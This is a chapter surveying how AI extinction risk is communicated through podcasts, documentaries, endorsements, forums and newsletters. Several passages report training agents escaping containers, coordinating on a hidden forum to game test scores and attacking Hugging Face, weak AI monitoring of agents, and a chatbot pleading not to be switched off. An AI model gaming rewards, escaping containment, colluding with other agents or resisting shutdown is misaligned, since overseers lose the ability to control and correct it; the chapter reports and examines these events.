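*Bankless* is a cryptocurrency podcast. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, invited Yudkowsky three months after the release of ChatGPT and expected a fairly ordinary conversation about AI. They titled the episode "We're All Gonna Die".

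Adams and Hoffman asked what makes intelligence general, why a machine would harm people, and whether there was any hope. Yudkowsky explained superintelligence with an analogy for investors. In an efficient market, an ordinary investor cannot pick out a share whose price is predictably too low, and he argued that people would likewise be unable to point to a superintelligence's move and say how it could have done better. He also said that nobody knew how to give such a system a chosen goal, and that he had very little hope left.

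The hosts checked that they had understood him but barely challenged him. They did not question his usual comparison between training and evolution. A month later, the AI researcher Quintin Pope posted a long list of objections on LessWrong. Pope argued that evolution shaped the way brains learn but could not supervise what each person learned, whereas developers choose a network's training data and adjust the network directly. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to what goals training produces. The hosts, who covered cryptocurrency, could hardly have been expected to raise this objection, and few of their listeners would have seen Pope's post.

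Adams and Hoffman sought other opinions that spring. They interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. People who listened only to the famous episode missed these other views.

### Kokotajlo on Rogan, September 2026

Kokotajlo's interview with Rogan came out on the same day as the resignation thread that set off the alarm of September 2026. Lambert writes that the timing made the two look like a coordinated campaign, but he thinks nobody involved knew how far the story would spread. Kokotajlo told Rogan that he had got in touch because of the attack on Hugging Face.

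*Можем все погибнуть* ("We could all die", 2026), a translation by the Russian state outlet ИноСМИ, reproduces the opening of Rogan's interview with Kokotajlo as dialogue. Rogan had heard of the attack on Hugging Face but asked Kokotajlo to explain it for listeners. Kokotajlo first defined an AI agent as a system that keeps working in some environment without waiting for a person's next message. In May, he said, agents in training at OpenAI had escaped their containers and set up a forum where they swapped tips on scoring higher in their tests. The company noticed when the volume of messages crashed the forum. It closed the gap and restarted the agents, which built another forum within a day or two. Some of the restarted agents later reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face.

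Rogan asked how this could happen with nobody watching. Kokotajlo answered that OpenAI had only a few thousand employees and perhaps a hundred thousand or a million agents running at once, so it relied on other AI systems to monitor them, and this group had been monitored badly. Rogan then asked whether the company had failed to foresee the problem or been careless. Kokotajlo leaned towards carelessness, because there had already been enough evidence that year that AI could behave like this.

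Kokotajlo's explanation of why the agents did it is the most useful part of the opening. The agents had been given hacking exercises that required them to break into a program and retrieve a code, but many of the exercises were faulty and had no solution. Agents that could not earn a high score in the intended way looked for another, and in doing so broke out of their test environment. Rogan asked whether OpenAI had made the tasks impossible on purpose. Kokotajlo said it had not, and that companies in a hurry were using AI agents to build training exercises for other agents without checking the exercises carefully.

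This is a clear explanation of how training can reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and Rogan's plain questions helped to produce it. But he asked for more of the story without testing it. Kokotajlo said it was an open secret that attempts to train honest and harmless AI do not really work, but his evidence was that systems are *not always* honest or harmless. A specialist might have asked how often they fail, or why agents that cheat for a high score would go on to seize power, which is the step that Thorstad and MIRI dispute. Instead Rogan asked whether Kokotajlo felt like the character at the start of *The Terminator* who explains the danger while nobody listens. Kokotajlo said yes, and added that he knew real people like the man with the gun in *Jurassic Park*, whose job is to keep the raptors under control.

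The numbers also needed checking. In the Russian text, hundreds of thousands of agents join the second forum, though this may be a translator's slip. In late August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety lab Redwood Research had published an investigation that found about 1,200 agents communicating and about 700 of them working together on the attack.

Patel (2026) had interviewed one of the investigators on his podcast a few days earlier. The episode, *Ajeya Cotra*, covers what the team had found and what it meant for training more capable systems. The investigators' account is stranger and more precise than the one Rogan's audience heard. The agents had turned part of a package repository, a store of shared software, into the main message board the team studied. One investigator had seen reports of agents leaving each other notes and assumed that journalists had garbled something.

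### Christiano on Patel's show, November 2026

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is a 99-minute interview subtitled "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Christiano invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen.

Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would have this ability within a year if nobody slowed down. He described a concrete scenario and explained why a system trained entirely inside a data centre might still be too powerful for people to compete with or control. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw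 their own models going wrong.

He thought better grading of models' work should help with alignment for the next few generations, but that no single existing approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hoped AI systems would work out the rest themselves, which is the most important and least specified part of his plan. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in their book.

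Patel knows the field far better than Adams, Hoffman or Rogan, but he too did little to challenge his guest. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the interview as, more than usual, a chance for the guest to explain himself and deliver an urgent message. Mowshowitz comments on the interview point by point and reports Christiano's estimate that pressing ahead at full speed has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Someone who listens only once could easily mix up the three estimates: one in three for a dangerous ability, one in two for a bad outcome, and at best even odds for any one safety method.

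### Specialist shows

| Show | Purpose and level | Main income |
|---|---|---|
| *80,000 Hours Podcast* | Long interviews for people who might work on AI; little mathematics | Donations to 80,000 Hours |
| *AXRP* | Researchers explain their own papers to people who know machine learning | Grants and listener donations |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | Developers, researchers and policy writers; fairly technical | Advertising |
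| *Future of Life Institute Podcast* | Interviews on AI risk for interested non-specialists | The institute |
| *Doom Debates* | The host argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone | Donations |
| *Dwarkesh Podcast* | Long interviews with AI researchers, historians and others | Advertising |

The *80,000 Hours Podcast* is openly intended to influence events. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) state its aim as helping the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI". They recorded an interview with Kokotajlo over two days in July 2026 about *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's proposal for how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the plan was desirable, what it would take to carry out, and what would probably happen without it. In an earlier episode, she played Kokotajlo the soundtrack of 80,000 Hours' own *AI 2027* video.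 This saved time, but listeners first heard the forecast in a version made to persuade them.

Some episodes give reasons to be less alarmed. In a 2026 episode Wiblin, the show's other main host, reviewed the evidence that AI progress was accelerating and found it less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with messy real-world tasks. Such assessments go out of date quickly. He had previously recorded a video on why experts expected human-level AI later than they used to, but opinion had swung back by the time he released it.

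Hosts with different specialities can test different parts of a claim. In August 2026 Kevin Frazier questioned Kokotajlo about Plan A on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The plan depends on both countries being very open about their AI research, and they mostly discussed how that might work in practice. Kokotajlo also appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* with Dean Ball, a policy writer who is wary of heavy regulation. They discussed four requirements for AI companies that both could support, rather than arguing about the probability of doom.

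Specialist shows demand more of their listeners. In *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz weighed the risks of one dominant AI against those of many competing ones, a question that makes little sense to listeners who do not yet accept that either is coming. Specialist hosts may also share their guests' assumptions, and so may catch a wrong number without questioning the main premise. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extinction risk, and Kokotajlo's episode of its podcast, *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster*, takes its title from his conclusion. In November 2026 the institute hosted Connor Leahy, another campaigner against superintelligence, for *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*.

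### Sceptics and debates

Podcasts can test a guest's views most directly by inviting someone who disagrees. Machine Learning Street Talk did this in *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, a two-hour discussion between Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Kokotajlo used trends in computing power to predict human-level AI by 2028. Marcus answered that the field had still not solved basic problems he had described in 2001. Listeners can at least tell that the two disagree about whether more computing power will solve those problems.

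Patel tried something similar in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he expected a debate but found much more agreement than he had planned for. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough to need a serious plan, and both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if safety might require a treaty. They also disagreed about whether the good behaviour of today's models is a reason to expect far more powerful ones to treat people well.

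They also made predictions for 2027, which give listeners a clearer way to find out who was right than any of the three long interviews described above. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Replies to a guest's argument usually come later, on another show. A couple of weeks after Yudkowsky appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast, the computer scientist Cal Newport spent more than an hour answering him in *The Case Against Superintelligence* (Newport). In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, an entrepreneur who has worked on AI for decades, discussed what the rogue agents had and had not shown. Klein's listeners would have to look for Newport's episode, and Rogan's for Kaplan's, so people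 who listen to only one side can end up thinking it has no good opponents.

On *All-In*, four technology investors discuss the news, and one of them, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI. The hosts have been hostile to "doomers" and often treat their warnings as an excuse for regulation. They understand the business well but also invest in it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes a wider "insular tech media sphere" in which technology people and journalists distrust each other, which makes sceptical outside interviewers less likely to be invited.

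Some of the fairer treatments come from people with no position to defend. In September 2026, WNYC's public radio programme *On the Media* ran *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, a conversation of about twenty minutes with the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman. He discussed how exaggerating AI's power and playing it down both lead people to misunderstand the technology. A month later, two programmers discussed extinction for seventy minutes in *Are We All Going To Die?*, an episode of Picture Me Coding, a small show about software. Neither is an AI researcher, but they linked to their sources, which included LeCun and other sceptics as well as Amodei and an extension of *AI 2027*, so listeners can follow them up. They concluded that "not ALL of us will die, but maybe some of us".

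### What audience figures measure

These shows have no common measure of audience size. A download means an app fetched an episode, often automatically, and nobody may ever play it. A YouTube view means somebody started the video and watched at least briefly. Someone who starts an episode on YouTube and finishes it in a podcast app may also count twice. Listening time would be a better measure, but mostly only the hosts and platforms can see it.

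Differences in how much of an episode people finish can reverse a ranking by views or downloads. Suppose a three-hour interview gets a million YouTube views and people watch 12 per cent on average, the figure Trazzi gave for his own most popular episodes. That is about 22 minutes each, or 360,000 hours in total. Another three-hour interview with only 200,000 downloads would reach 420,000 hours if people heard 70 per cent of it. The 70 per cent is an assumption, though people who are driving or washing up probably do stay longer than people at a screen. Long podcasts scored poorly in Chen and Abramovitch's study of cost-effectiveness, which relied on guesses for many of these numbers.

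A three-hour interview gives a guest time to make the whole case, but many viewers may not stay for it. If they watched for an average of 22 minutes, many viewers of Kokotajlo's interview would hear about the forum and the hack but leave before he explained how superintelligence might follow.

Hosts are almost the only listeners whose reactions are on record. Patel introduced Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* in 2025 by saying that he "came in skeptical" and had learned a lot by putting his objections to Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander. In November 2026 he published an essay arguing that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He then answered his audience's objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), including one from a reader who used AI at work every day, saw no sign of this, and asked whether Patel had a real job. His guests may have helped to change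 his mind, but AI also improved a great deal in that time. His reaction may also not be typical, since few listeners question AI researchers for a living.

Advertisers have a better way to find out what an audience does. The Cognitive Revolution has carried advertisements for Anthropic's Claude and for MATS, a twelve-week research programme in AI alignment and related fields. Each advertisement sends listeners to a web address containing the show's initials, presumably so that the sponsor can count the visitors who came from the show. MATS could therefore learn how many applicants the podcast sent, but not how many of them were already worried about AI before they heard it.

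## Documentaries, television and famous messengers

People who buy a cinema ticket usually stay to the end, so a documentary can hold more of its audience's attention than a three-hour podcast. Documentaries also need speakers viewers want to hear, and those about AI risk have relied heavily on famous people.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell while each was expecting a first child. Roher appears in the film as an anxious father-to-be trying to find out what sort of world his son will live in. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the team spoke to about 140 people beforehand and interviewed more than 40 on camera.

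Roher starts with people who expect disaster, such as Yudkowsky. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish explains instrumental convergence by pointing out that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. Roher tells his pregnant wife what he has heard, and she tells him to find some hope. He then meets optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to speed up. Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru appear in a part about deepfakes, inequality and the electricity and water that AI uses. Finally, Roher questions the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg do not appear.

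In *Movie Review*, Mowshowitz calls the film brilliant but cannot remember hearing the word "alignment" in it. Viewers learn why a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but probably hear little about why training might produce such goals. Mowshowitz also complains that the optimists offer hardly any argument except that earlier technologies turned out well. He takes this as a sign that nobody has a good case for not worrying at all. Robin Hanson replied that better arguments for a low risk may exist even if nobody in the film made them. Hanson's point is stronger, because Roher chose the optimists and edited their answers.

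Roher asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. Yudkowsky says he would not have one, while an optimist quoted in Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) calls it "the best possible time in human history". Anyone can understand the question, but the answers are a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously and still sides with the optimists, because he thinks a short life is far better for a child than none.

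The film gives each camp a long turn to speak, partly to persuade AI executives to take part. In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, the producer Daniel Kwan explains that executives gain nothing from appearing in a documentary they do not control, so the team had to make one even-handed enough for them to accept. Roher then kept the interviews friendly, which Mowshowitz thinks was sensible, since Roher did not know enough to ask harder questions. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) objects that the film hardly explores the executives' "gigantic conflict of interest".

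Even gentle questions can put useful statements on record. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing AI to a train and telling Roher that "you can't step in front of the train and stop it". By September of that year, Amodei was asking for AI development to slow down.

Critics mostly liked the film. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 86 per cent of 57 reviews were positive. It was praised by both Verdon and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who agree on very little else. The harshest review came from one of the interviewees. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film a vehicle for hype and complain that Roher left false claims unchallenged, such as one speaker's claim that AI can make pictures "from scratch", when these systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures.

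Muldowney and Bender prefer Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same festival and connects modern AI with the history of statistics and eugenics. Bender appears in that film too. Veatch's film is a better source on where some of the industry's ideas came from, but a technology with a discreditable history can still be powerful or dangerous.

### Ticket sales and the campaign

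*The AI Doc* took in $1,271,825 during a two-week run in 786 American cinemas, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that implies an audience of about 106,000 people. The opening weekend brought in $822 per cinema, which implies roughly 70 people at each over three days. If everyone watched all 104 minutes, cinema audiences spent about 180,000 hours on the film, an eighth of the time people had spent on 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video by the end of 2025.

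The film later went to Peacock and, in mid-September 2026, to Netflix. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. That figure describes how many people have access to the services, not how many watched the film. The timing was good, since public alarm about AI surged that month. In October, Roher told Democracy Now!, in *The AI Doc* (2026), that he was "really scared" and was struggling to stop thinking about what he had learned.

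The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin helped found, became well known for criticising social media. In the Center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind “The AI Doc”*, the film's producers recall that Harris and Raskin approached them soon after ChatGPT came out. Kwan recruited another producer, Ted Tremper, by sending him *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk in which Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and warned that companies were about to repeat its mistakes. Harris and Raskin also appear as interviewees in *The AI Doc*.

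They wanted the film to do for AI what *The Day After* (1983), a television drama about nuclear war, had done for disarmament. More than 100 million people watched the drama in one night, about a thousand times the cinema audience for *The AI Doc*. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the drama left him greatly depressed, though Harris grants that it did not produce the 1987 arms treaty by itself. Kwan thinks nuclear war has one obvious worst case to put on screen, whereas AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies".

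Center for Humane Technology's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* sets out the release campaign, which asked viewers to use a discussion guide with friends and join The Human Movement. Harris promoted it on Bill Maher's television show and Oprah Winfrey's podcast. The movement's seven principles, listed on the campaign page *The AI Doc*, cover company liability, chatbots that imitate people, jobs, personal data and international limits. None of them mentions extinction. This has helped attract allies as different as the Center for AI Safety and a group of Buddhists, but someone who leaves the film frightened of superintelligence will find that the movement's programme is much broader.

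Near the end of the film, Harris argues for a narrow path between letting everyone have powerful AI and shutting development down, and Roher's closing call to action is close to this view. It is also the position of an organisation that helped to start the film and now recruits from its audience, but a viewer could easily take it for just the sensible middle of 40 opinions. The organisation is open about its involvement on its own web pages, but people who find the film on Netflix may never see them.

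### Other films, talks and television

Earlier productions were less balanced. Bostrom (2015) and the writer Sam Harris (2016) each gave a TED talk, a format in which one speaker talks for about fifteen minutes without an opponent. Harris asked his audience to accept that intelligence is information processing, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He then argued that superintelligence would follow, however slow the progress. His talk introduces the first claim in the argument for AI risk neatly, but it mostly leaves out the argument about what goals a superintelligence would have.

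Musk was the most famous interviewee in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), and he paid to make it free to stream over its opening weekend. The film also included Jerry Kaplan, who was still telling interviewers in 2026 that the doomers were wrong.

In 2023, Hinton did more than any film to put the subject on television. He left Google that May to speak freely. In October, Scott Pelley of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him why people could not just turn a malevolent system off. Hinton answered in a few seconds, without technical terms, that it would be very good at persuading people because it would have learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli.

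*Deepfaking Sam Altman* is one of two productions from 2026 in which machines do some of the talking. Its director, Adam Bhala Lough, could not get an interview with Altman, so he commissioned a chatbot that imitated him. In one scene the bot pleads not to be switched off, "for the sake of the greater good". Liedtke suggests that this may show the bot's true character. But the scene is weak evidence that the bot wanted anything, since a chatbot built to play a persuasive executive in a film about AI may plead for its life because that suits the part.

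Netflix's *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film about the attack on Hugging Face, has better material. Pozirekides (2026) writes in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* that hundreds of agents took about 17,000 actions over two days. The filmmakers drew on METR's investigation for the agents' messages to each other, then used AI to generate a different voice for each agent. They chose voices to match the exclamation marks and words of surprise in the messages. This makes the agents easy to follow, but viewers hear excitement that the filmmakers inferred from text.

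### Famous people and their reasons

Hinton and Bengio have the best claim to be heard. They helped invent the methods behind modern AI and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. Self-interest is also an unlikely motive, because they are warning about their own life's work. But LeCun shared the award and disagrees with them, so readers can't decide who is right by credentials alone.

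Hawking had no such standing. When he told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", the remark made headlines because of his work on black holes. Bender and Hanna charge that warnings of doom are a sales pitch, but Hawking had nothing to sell. The charge better fits people like Gates, the Microsoft co-founder who said in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned, and Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI and then xAI.

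Tremper replies to this in his conversation with the Center for Humane Technology. He says the makers of asbestos and leaded petrol hid how dangerous their products were, while the heads of AI companies say on record that theirs could be catastrophic. He accepts that they are also hyping AI. But a warning can help sell a product and still be true, and it also makes regulation more likely, which few advertisers want. The companies' motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

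Writers, entertainers and politicians have less to gain and usually know less about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Harari, the actor Stephen Fry and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, alongside Hinton and Bengio. A month later the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University. Sanders talks more about jobs and the power of billionaires than about rogue AI.

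Bannon and Sanders each reach followers who would ignore the other, and together they make the worry about AI harder to dismiss as partisan, though neither adds evidence that AI is dangerous. Explaining the danger is also a different skill from understanding it. Fox News' *The AI Doc review* picks Harari, Raskin and Harris, none of whom is an AI researcher, as the people who best describe the present moment.

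### How one book collected its endorsements

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gained this kind of support through advance copies, which MIRI sent months before publication to people whose endorsement would be useful, often without knowing whether they would agree. The geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke all endorsed the book, though one of those involved had expected them to reject it or never read it. Bernanke got it through a supporter's childhood friend, the son of a prominent economist, who read an early copy and passed on the recommendation.

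Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, also gave quotations. The entertainers included Fry, Mark Ruffalo, Patton Oswalt and the singer Grimes, and one enthusiast hoped to get the Pope as well.

Readers on LessWrong pointed out that anybody who asks enough famous people will get some favourable answers. Someone else compared endorsements to job references, which employers find useful even though applicants choose them. The comparison is weak because an applicant must choose from the few people who know their work, while a publisher can approach anyone. MIRI replied that it had sent out few copies and received few negative reactions, though some people never responded. It had also met people who found the book compelling but not wholly convincing and did not want to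 say so in public. Many officials and members of Congress praised the book privately but declined to comment publicly. The published list therefore leaves out supporters who would not speak publicly, as well as critics.

It can also mislead readers about what the endorsers believe. In June 2023, days after signing the one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed that risk. His quotation for the book recommends it on "the very real risks of AI", which is compatible with rejecting the claim in its title. Most people who see his name on the cover will assume that he accepts that claim. The endorsements are fair evidence that serious people found the book worth reading, but very weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

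### Whether the messenger changes minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has come closest to measuring this. In April 2023 it showed seven news items to seven groups of 50 Americans. Its report, *AI X-risk in the News*, gives the share of each group that named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time, or ranked it higher, after seeing the item. The share was 52 per cent for *The Economist*, 48 per cent each for CNBC, CNN and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, and about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with under 60 per cent for Fox.

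The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but trust may not explain it. Each outlet had its own item, so the wording differed as well as the messenger. The participants came from Prolific, a survey website, and a commenter on the Observatory's earlier study noted that 74 per cent of Prolific's users had voted for Biden over Trump. A more conservative sample might have responded better to Fox.

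The comparison is cleaner between two groups that read articles from the same magazine, *TIME*. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, while the one by Yampolskiy and the Observatory's own director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4. But both articles raised people's concern by 1.3 points out of 10, so it is hard to say that either was more persuasive.

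Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes the earlier study, which had 500 American and Dutch participants. A CNN clip featuring Hawking did especially well. One commenter credited his reputation as a genius, and another credited the smooth speaking of the writer James Barrat, who appears in the same clip. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people the same words under different names. They would need about 400 people per name to detect a ten-point difference reliably, eight times as many as the Observatory had in each group.

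AI scientists may not be the best messengers. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* covers surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which AI scientists came last for credibility, mainly because people feared that their research was having dangerous unintended consequences. This might hurt Hinton less than most AI scientists, since he has voiced the same fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) casts doubt on whether even the most prominent warnings have done much to mobilise the public.

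Some evidence suggests that describing events persuades people better than citing famous names. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first script, Engagious cited the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason for people to worry too. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard before, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

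Engagious gives no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the size of the effect is unknown. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants began bringing up *2001*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

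## Forums, Reddit, Discord, blogs and newsletters

People who discuss AI risk online leave a written record, unlike most people who watch a film or listen to a podcast. The record covers only people who write, and some of them write a great deal.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) share much of their software and rank posts similarly. Members vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each a score called karma. Members who have earned a lot of karma cast heavier votes, so they have the most say over what everyone else sees. A strong upvote from one of them can count several times as much as a newcomer's. On comments, people can also vote separately on whether they agree, which lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

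LessWrong's moderators check new members' first contributions, and language models have made this much harder. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the site, said in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that the amount of new material had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. It said better tools had cut the time moderators needed by about 40 per cent. It also said chatbots seemed to be sending the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day by recommending it as a good place to talk about AI.

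LessWrong had about 4.2 million users in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Only 279 people answered its members' survey for 2024. Their median age was 31, 92 per cent were male at birth, and more than half worked or studied in computing. About 36 per cent called themselves liberal, 28 per cent libertarian and 5 per cent conservative. Some 22 per cent had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, more than through any other source. The book also accounted for 8 of the 42 who had joined within the past year, a decade after Yudkowsky finished it.

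Although AI is a constant subject on LessWrong, only 24 per cent of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29 per cent answered "sorta".

Surveys disagree about how strongly effective altruists support longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a moral priority. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports lukewarm support. A critic replied that an earlier survey had found strong support among the most engaged effective altruists and less among the rest. The newer survey's organisers answered that nearly everyone in their sample was highly engaged. They had also asked respondents to guess what the community thought, and the guesses were closer to the earlier survey's results than respondents' own answers were. Members may therefore be wrong about what other members believe.

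People who develop ideas on the forums often take them elsewhere. In 2021 Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast, on LessWrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and he wrote the promised sequel only after leaving the company. Scott Alexander, who helped him write it, thought that by then the original forecast read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the intervening years.

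Ideas can also spread without people noticing where they came from. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, said the risks that people in China wanted to discuss were very similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He did not know how far such posts had caused the similarity. Lightcone goes further and claims that LessWrong has heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone was trying to raise $3 million when it made this claim and chose its own examples, but the claim is plausible to people who have followed these companies.

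### Reddit and Discord

Reddit consists of thousands of groups, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. By mid-2025 r/singularity had more than three million members, r/artificial had about one million, and r/ControlProblem had tens of thousands. These totals include people who joined years ago and never came back, and Reddit has since replaced them with counts of weekly visitors.

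r/ControlProblem takes its name from the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and for a time its moderators required people to pass a short quiz on the subject before posting. r/artificial covers AI news of every kind. Members of r/singularity mostly look forward to rapid progress, though enough of them worry about it that some enthusiasts left for a stricter group, r/accelerate, which bans people who want to slow AI down. Someone who asks whether AI is dangerous could therefore get very different answers from these groups.

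*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) analyses about 34,000 comments from 388 subreddits, written in the six months after ChatGPT came out. The researchers searched for AI-related keywords, used a program called BERTopic to group comments with similar meanings, and labelled the groups by hand. The discussion was spread across many topics, and the ten largest groups covered only 29 per cent of it. Art accounted for 745 comments and the automation of jobs for 581, each around 2 per cent. People in technology subreddits mostly discussed the models themselves, while those elsewhere were more interested in social questions such as losing their jobs.

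Another popular topic was whether AI could become self-aware. Of the leading topics, this is the closest to AI risk, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument does not require a machine to be conscious. The comments were also written before the open letter's long aftermath and before OpenAI's agents escaped, so they are a poor guide to what Reddit users worry about now.

Discord servers are chat rooms that people usually join through an invitation link, and search engines cannot index most of what members write. Volunteers on Robert Miles's server first answered questions that viewers had left under his videos, then built a website of answers. PauseAI, a protest group, uses its server to organise volunteers. EleutherAI started as a Discord server in 2020 for people who wanted to build open language models, so such servers can also speed up AI development. Hardly anyone has studied these conversations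 systematically, but Discord reaches people the forums miss. When LessWrong's survey organiser advertised the 2023 edition in several places, about 17 per cent of respondents found it through Discord.

### Blogs and newsletters

In early 2015, Tim Urban explained much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with jokes and stick figures in a two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why. The first part explains why progress might speed up and why AI might not stop at the human level. The second includes a story about a small company that builds a machine called Turry to practise writing thank-you notes by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone, and starts filling space with notes.

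The Turry story is the paperclip story, but Urban adds likeable engineers who make one understandable mistake by connecting Turry to the internet for an hour. He presents the likely outcomes as extinction or immortality. That makes the essay exciting, but leaves little room for a future in which AI works as intended and a few people use it to dominate everyone else. Ten years later, 18 people in LessWrong's survey named another blog that had sent them there, and two of them named Wait But Why.

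Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, covers AI, psychiatry, politics and many other subjects. According to *Open Thread 413*, most posts are free and some are for paying subscribers. Readers have also set up an unofficial subreddit and Discord server. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew 5,975 responses, more than twenty times as many as LessWrong's survey. Of those who answered a question about whether they were rationalists, about 13 per cent said yes, 44 per cent said "sorta" and 44 per cent said no. Alexander therefore brings arguments from LessWrong to many people who do not consider themselves part of the rationalist community.

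Mowshowitz writes very long weekly roundups of AI news, with point-by-point replies to other people's claims. They suit readers who already follow the subject closely. *Transformer* publishes shorter reported pieces on the politics of AI, which are much easier for newcomers to follow.

The best-known sceptics also have newsletters. Gary Marcus argues that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not fix this, though he also wants strict regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed theirs *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, after an essay in which they compared AI to electricity. They expect businesses to take decades to reorganise around it, which would give societies time to adapt. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *AI Panic* is mostly about the people who warn of extinction, including their language and funding.

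All of these except Wait But Why use Substack, which handles subscriptions and keeps 10 per cent of the income. If 50,000 people receive a newsletter and 3 per cent of them pay $100 a year, the writer earns $135,000, all of it from 1,500 people. Those subscribers need to feel that they are getting their money's worth and something they cannot find elsewhere, so writers have an incentive to publish often and take a distinct position.

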